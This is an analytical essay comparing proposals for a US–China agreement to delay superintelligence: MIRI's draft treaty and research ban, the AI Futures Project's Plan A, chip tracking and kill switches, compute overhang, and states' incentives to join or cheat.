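At the faster rate, governments would have to monitor gaming computers within five years. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it wrong in any case. At the slower rate, governments would have a few more years. They might have many more, because most of the gain behind that rate came from one change, the switch to transformers.

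Averages also hide sudden jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. Another such discovery might give inspectors little warning, and a different approach to AI might not need many chips.

The treaty's chip rules would do little to prevent innovations like those Barnett studied. Researchers could have developed about half of them with eight H100s, and the treaty would leave up to 16 unmonitored.

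The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of AI chips. A technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

To enforce such an agreement, governments would interview researchers, keep track of where they worked and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But around 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions know the basics. Governments could watch the leading companies' researchers fairly closely, but not everyone who knows the basics.

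Scher and colleagues based their draft on the assumption, now out of date, that existing models couldn't contribute much to AI research, so inspectors needed to look mainly for new training. They warned that control would become much harder once models could do such research, because inspectors would also have to monitor how people used them. Within a year, Anthropic's models were doing part of the company's research. A treaty signed now would need much closer supervision of ordinary computing than their draft requires.

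### Plan A and published algorithms

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, explains how the agreement would work.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, then trace the existing ones and move them to data centres that both sides can audit. Companies keep training models there, below a ceiling on capability that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the most brilliant people and spend several years using those models to study how to make superintelligence safe.

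Plan A, described in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, lets computing power grow and tries to slow the improvement of algorithms, because governments can count chips and, if necessary, destroy them, but can't undo a discovery. Yet it would also make companies publish their architectures and training methods, though data centres that serve customers would stay private.

Publication is supposed to slow research by making it less profitable. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 billion to find a method that halves its training costs. If it keeps the method secret for a year, it can build better models than its rivals and win their customers, but if the rivals can read about the method immediately, they get the same benefit without paying for the research. Companies would then prefer to spend on more chips, which they don't have to share. Publication would also let outsiders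 spot dangerous methods, which the two governments could agree to ban.

But a large company would still have reasons to look for better methods. If a discovery cut Anthropic's compute bill by 10 percent, the company would save about $1 billion a quarter, even if every competitor saved as much. Competition might force it to pass some of the savings on to customers. The company would also have a head start in using its own discovery, because a written description seldom includes all the practical details.

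### Would banning the exchange of ideas work better?

Supporters of a research ban take the opposite view from Plan A. They think the field advances mainly because researchers share their findings, so stopping that sharing would slow progress more than any other measure. *Why a research ban?*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses the 2017 transformer paper as its example. It argues that outlawing the publication of new algorithms would deter perhaps 99.9 percent of people and nearly all companies.

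That percentage is a guess. If it were right, about 70 of the 70,000 people who attend the top conferences would continue their work. They would have trouble finding an employer, a journal or a grant, but 70 capable people could still make a discovery, especially if a government secretly supported them. One critic of Plan A would also make it illegal to found an AI laboratory, invest in one or pay an AI researcher.

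OpenAI used Google's transformer paper, which fits the view that free exchange speeds up the field. But Google and others kept paying for research while they published it, which counts against Plan A, though the research earned little money at the time.

The leading American companies became secretive after ChatGPT, which supports Plan A's assumption that they invest partly to have something their rivals lack. DeepSeek is a counterexample, since it kept developing new methods while publishing many of them.

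Secrecy between companies didn't slow the leaders, whose models improved faster in 2025 and 2026 than before. A research ban would be much stronger, because colleagues inside each company would also have to stop sharing ideas. There is no precedent for that in AI, and the nearest ones come from weapons research. Under a 1946 American law, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case as moot. Secrecy and controls on nuclear material probably limited the number of nuclear powers, but India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still built bombs.

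A ban could also leave only government inspectors knowing about a powerful new algorithm. The public then couldn't judge the danger, and both governments could secretly use the algorithm. Under Plan A, everyone would know about it, including anyone with hidden chips. Neither policy deals well with a discovery that makes superintelligence possible on a few hundred chips. Until such a discovery, a ban seems more likely to slow research, because it removes researchers' salaries and colleagues as well as some of their profits. Plan A's publication requirement is easier to enforce than a ban and does less damage to science.

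### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Anyone can copy an algorithm for free, but very few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, using lithography machines that only ASML makes, and two or three companies dominate the production of high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues think most AI chips may come from two or three factories. Inspectors could register each chip there and track it to a data centre.

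Chips are also essential to developers, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as one of the main reasons for monitoring chips. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 H100s hard to hide because of its size and electricity demand, and think intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect detection to be very difficult below 100.

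The AI Futures Project estimates that governments could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips by combining such searches with sales records. The remaining 1.5 percent could still matter, because at the end of 2025 that share of the world's stock was equivalent to 300,000 H100s, which could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about 11 weeks. One country's hidden share would be smaller, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. But the world's stock is growing quickly, and if it reached the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of 2026, 1.5 percent would be 750,000.

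Even when only a few companies make advanced chips, some can reach restricted buyers, as when TSMC made processors that probably ended up with Huawei. China is also building its own chip supply chain. That wouldn't matter much if China joined the agreement and admitted inspectors, but it would make it easier for China to leave later, because it would no longer depend on foreign factories.

Controls also weaken over time for other reasons. Each new generation of chips does more work with the same electricity, so a secret data centre with a given computing capacity can be smaller. Better ways of training over the internet would let a developer use many small sites instead of one large building. These are reasons for MIRI's proposed ban on hardware research and decentralised training. Plan A instead aims to finish its work within a decade or two, before these changes make cheating easy.

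Better monitoring could offset some of this. Engineers could build mechanisms into chips that reveal what the chips are doing or let inspectors disable them remotely. Scher and colleagues expect that it will take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can resist covert tampering by a government, and more time to get them into data centres. Until then, inspectors would have to visit in person.

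### Would a halt store up a sudden jump?

The overhang objection is that a halt might be less safe than steady development, because it may only postpone progress and then release it all at once. If governments banned more capable AI for five years but let companies keep making chips and researchers keep looking for better methods, a laboratory could combine five years of both in one training run when the ban ended. Society would then have to deal with five years of progress in a few months, and safety researchers would have had no chance to study the models in between.

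The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. The table assumes that annual spending on chips stays at its 2025 level, that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year, and that no chips wear out. It uses the same two rates of improvement in methods as before, 1.9 and 3 times a year.

| What continues during a five-year halt | Growth in chip stock | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute |
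|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production and research | 9 times | 25 to 243 times | About 220 to 2,150 times |
| Only research | None | 25 to 243 times | 25 to 243 times |
| Only chip production | 9 times | None | 9 times |
| Neither | None | None | None |

The estimate in the first row is probably too high, since many chips would fail or become obsolete in five years and researchers would find less if they couldn't test ideas in large models. But even the third row is a big jump for a laboratory to make at once.

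AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reviewed several hundred graphs of technological progress. It looked for past cases in which an outside factor stopped a technology's progress while an important input kept improving, and progress then caught up quickly.

The closest match was the land speed record. Racers stopped setting records in 1939 because of the Second World War and made little further progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Once racers put jet engines in cars, the record rose very quickly for two years, though it didn't quite return to its old trend. Optical cables and particle accelerators also had pauses followed by rapid growth, but technical difficulties caused those pauses, not a ban or a war.

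AI Impacts suggests three reasons why overhang is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. When biologists ended their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, for example, strict rules replaced it. A ban also drives away investors and talented people, who may not return. If the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input also improves more slowly.

This is weaker evidence against overhang in AI than it looks. Few technologies have had a long ban that later ended, so there were few chances to observe a jump. As a reader noted in reply to AI Impacts, progress in many technologies depends mainly on research into the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on compute, which could keep getting cheaper during a pause. A comment on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* adds a possible example from arms control. Naval tonnage data seem to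 show an overhang for the United States between the world wars, when a treaty limited warships, and perhaps for Italy, but not for the other great powers.

If OpenAI's pretraining jumped in 2026 because the company finally applied two years of unused ideas and chips, as gw suspects, then a pause at one AI laboratory has already produced an overhang. But OpenAI's researchers were still working and its chips were still arriving, and some kinds of halt would stop the research, the chip deliveries or both.

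The objection therefore applies best to a halt that stops large training runs but leaves chip production and research alone. Demand for chips might then stay high, because companies would still need them to run existing models. MIRI's draft avoids much of the problem by banning research and allowing governments to limit chip production. But it leaves existing chips in place, so a country that withdrew could start a large run quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would mean such a country needed perhaps a decade to rebuild, but everyone would lose the use of today's AI.

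Plan A is much more exposed to cheating. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that the plan would hold back software just before AI could improve itself explosively, while companies built up enormous amounts of compute. Anyone who broke the agreement could apply all the banned techniques almost at once and might have superintelligence within a week. A government that feared somebody else would do this could be tempted to do it first.

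The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth in compute reversible. If the agreement failed, each side could destroy the chips the other had installed since the agreement began, for example with built-in kill switches. If this worked, it would remove much of the overhang, but the published algorithms and older chips would remain. Each government would have to trust a switch that it could never fully test, and accept that its rival could shut down much of its economy.

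*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by a supporter of the plan, acknowledges that a badly run pause could leave the world worse off by using up political support and lead time while chips accumulate. It still considers even a naive slowdown probably better than none.

### Why states would join or cheat

China has a simple reason to join Plan A, which would turn a race it is losing into an enforced tie. The United States would give up its lead, so its leaders would have to believe either that superintelligence was too dangerous to build in a hurry or that the lead wouldn't last. American companies would lose more than Chinese ones, because they have signed contracts for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing, expecting better models to bring in more revenue.

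The United States and China can't stop frontier AI alone for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Their draft agreement therefore rewards other countries for joining. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while exporters would normally refuse to supply non-members. Countries that still tried to build superintelligence would face sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt their projects. Plan A would offer other countries data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth they produce.

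Whether a member cheats depends on its chance of success and on what it expects to gain. In simplified form, cheating pays if:

chance of success × advantage gained > chance of being caught × penalty

If the advantage is worth ten times as much as the penalty, cheating is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 9 percent. Hardly any penalty could deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it control of the world, but a government that expects superintelligence to kill everyone has nothing to gain by cheating. An agreement would therefore be far more stable if leaders shared MIRI's view of the danger. If they didn't, preventing cheating would depend mostly on inspections.

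Under MIRI's draft treaty, the United States and China could each block an inspection of its own territory. When a member suspects another of cheating, inspectors can demand access to a site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees unanimously, and the two countries would be the council's first two members. The other country could still use its satellites, spies and whistleblowers, and could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt. But it would then have to choose between tolerating the suspected project, leaving the treaty and attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed country.

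Agreements also end for reasons unrelated to cheating. Astral Codex Ten notes that American and Russian limits on nuclear weapons lasted for decades before Russia's war in Ukraine led to their suspension in 2023. They expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A's designers see such failures as a reason to make quick use of the time an agreement provides. Scher and colleagues propose introducing their agreement in stages, starting with information exchanges, because in 2025 neither government was worried enough to accept all of it.
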